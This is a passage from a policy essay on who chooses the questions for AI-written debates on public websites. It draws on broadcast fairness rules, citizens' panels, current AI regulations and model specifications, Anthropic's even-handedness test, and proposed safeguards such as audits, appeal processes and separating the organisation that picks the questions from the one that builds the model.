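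Its most striking use was against the false impression left by cigarette advertisements. In 1967, the FCC decided that stations running them also had to give significant time to the case against smoking. Average cigarette consumption fell in each of the next three years. It rose again after Congress's ban took the advertisements off the air in 1971, which also ended stations' duty to run the replies. Other things changed in those years, so this doesn't prove that the replies worked. But it's a rare case in which the side that stations were forced to add was the accurate one. The FCC had ordered a reply to advertising, which is easier to justify than ordering a reply to a scientific finding.

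The FCC dropped the fairness doctrine in 1987, arguing that it discouraged stations from covering controversy at all, since each programme could create a duty to air a reply. The economists Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa later found that news and talk formats spread quickly on radio after the repeal, which fits that argument. However, AM stations were also losing their music audiences to FM and needed something else to broadcast. The growth in talk radio also doesn't mean that coverage became more balanced, since many of the new shows were openly partisan.

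Britain still requires broadcasters to report news with "due impartiality", which doesn't mean equal time for every view. Broadcasters choose the questions and the guests, and the regulator, Ofcom, judges complaints afterwards. In 2018, it ruled against the BBC's *Today* programme for failing to challenge the former minister Nigel Lawson's false statements about the climate. The ruling shows that a regulator can require accuracy as well as balance, but it came about eight months after the interview, too late to help most of the people who had listened.

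A balanced debate can also be narrow. Cardiff University researchers who studied BBC coverage in 2007 and 2012 found that Labour and Conservative politicians dominated its political sources. A debate between two parties, or any tool that allows exactly two sides, can treat both sides equally and still leave out any position that both reject.

### Citizens as editors

In Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, around 20 voters examine a ballot measure on behalf of other voters. A state commission chooses one or more of the measures that have already qualified for the ballot. The voters, randomly selected to resemble the state's population, spend several days questioning the campaigns and independent experts. They then write a one-page statement for the official voters' pamphlet, with the facts they consider most reliable and the best reasons for and against the measure.

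John Gastil and colleagues studied the 2010 review of a measure that set longer minimum sentences for some crimes. In a survey experiment, people who read the panel's statement were much less likely to support the measure, although it still passed. In later experiments, Kristinn Már and Gastil found that reading such statements made voters' factual beliefs more accurate, even when the facts didn't suit their political side. This is some of the most encouraging evidence for giving the public both sides. But the panel had already sorted the stronger claims from the weaker ones, which readers of paired AI arguments must do themselves. The review has had to rely on donations and grants, which makes planning hard.

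Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, depend even more on written material. The organisers and their sponsors choose the subject and prepare the briefing, which an advisory committee with members from opposing sides checks for accuracy and balance. Participants usually learn a good deal and often change their views, though the briefing may not be the main reason.

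A debate website could copy the vetting cheaply. Before publishing a case against rent control, for example, it could ask economists who oppose rent control whether the AI had represented their views well. Some groups would refuse to help or approve only propaganda, but editors would still learn more from their objections than from another AI's opinion of the text.

### What current AI rules require

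No government or company seems to have written AI rules with public debates in mind. The existing rules mostly concern how a model answers, so they would cover the two arguments better than the choice of question.

President Trump's July 2025 order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be ideologically neutral and truthful, which includes acknowledging uncertainty. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In guidance from December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to put these principles into contracts and to collect documents from vendors, such as descriptions of the model and its acceptable uses.

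A federal agency could probably still buy a tool for paired arguments under the order, because users can see that each case is partisan. The order wouldn't stop the agency from choosing self-serving motions. The order also shows how hard it is for a government to write a neutrality rule that is itself neutral, since it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma.

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban might cover a debate that used invented evidence to talk patients out of a life-saving treatment, but it almost certainly wouldn't cover a slanted list of motions, because each page could be accurate and nobody could trace a specific harm to the list.

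Tsirtsis and colleagues looked at other parts of EU law and concluded that the kind of bias they found is probably legal. The AI Act treats systems intended to influence votes as high-risk, but a general debate tool has no such stated purpose. The Act also requires publishers to disclose when AI wrote a text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. This exemption gives publishers a modest reason to involve editors, though a website could add a label instead.

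In earlier versions of its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI told models to describe significant viewpoints fairly without making fringe ones seem more credible than they are. In October 2026, it reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and human agency. The foundation is now faithfulness to what people intend, within limits that OpenAI sets. On a debate website, the model would therefore probably follow the operator's reasonable instructions about sides and format. This leaves most of the power over the agenda with the operator, and OpenAI can change the policy at any time.

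In November 2025, Anthropic published a test that comes closer to what a debate tool needs. It uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 political topics, and the prompts in each pair make similar requests from opposing sides. For example, one might ask for an essay supporting a Democratic policy and the other for an essay supporting the Republican alternative. An AI grader then compares the quality of the two answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed in 94% of pairs, by Anthropic's own measure.

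An auditor could use the same method to check whether a model writes weaker cases for one side. But a high score is desirable only when both sides have a good case. If a model argued equally well that vaccines do and don't cause autism, it would pass the test but mislead readers. The test also starts from topics that Anthropic chose, so it can't show whether someone else's choice of topics is fair.

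### Safeguards and their weaknesses

An operator should publish its selection criteria before it picks any claims, and explain how each chosen claim meets them. But a criterion such as "informed people disagree" could justify almost any list. To test for this, operators could give outsiders the same criteria and a mix of claims the website had accepted and rejected, without revealing which were which. If the outsiders made very different choices, the criteria would be doing little to limit the editors.

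Readers can't see which motions the operator rejected unless the website publishes a log of them. In the oil company example, the log might contain many rejected claims about oil spills. But it would also publicize false claims, and campaigners could submit the same one thousands of times and then say that the website was censoring them. The operator could combine duplicates and give a one-sentence reason for each rejection, though some people would still treat a rejection as proof of a cover-up.

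People should also be able to appeal against a motion or its wording. The California Secretary of State (2026), for example, put the official ballot titles and summaries on public display and allowed for court-ordered changes until 10 August 2026, almost three months before the vote. But appeals favour groups that can afford lawyers, and a false rumour may do most of its damage in a day. For breaking news, the website could publish first and hear appeals within hours, as long as it notified people who had read the earlier version. Groups with staff to spare would still file most of the appeals.

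Outside auditors could look for the kind of bias found in Grok by removing instructions one at a time, or swapping the sides, and comparing the results. The Grok audit was possible because the company had published its instructions, which many companies don't do. An audit can also go out of date as soon as the developer changes the model. Auditors would need access to the full instructions, notice of every change, and the right to publish without the operator's approval. Companies will object that publishing the instructions helps people manipulate the system. That is a reason to show some details only to the auditors, though the public would then have to trust the auditors.

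The most important safeguard is to keep the organisation that chooses the questions separate from the one that makes the model. A public broadcaster, for example, could run the selection process, buy models from two competing developers and assign them to sides at random. Neither developer could then choose a question that suited its business or weaken the opposing case. But the broadcaster and the developers could blame each other if something went wrong, so one named editor would need to take responsibility for the page. Formal separation also offers little protection if the same government or donor funds everyone involved.

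An expert review, a citizens' panel and an appeal all take time and money. They might be worth it for a question that millions of people will read about for years, such as whether nuclear power is safe. For most false claims, they would take far more work than having a knowledgeable editor write and sign a short correction.
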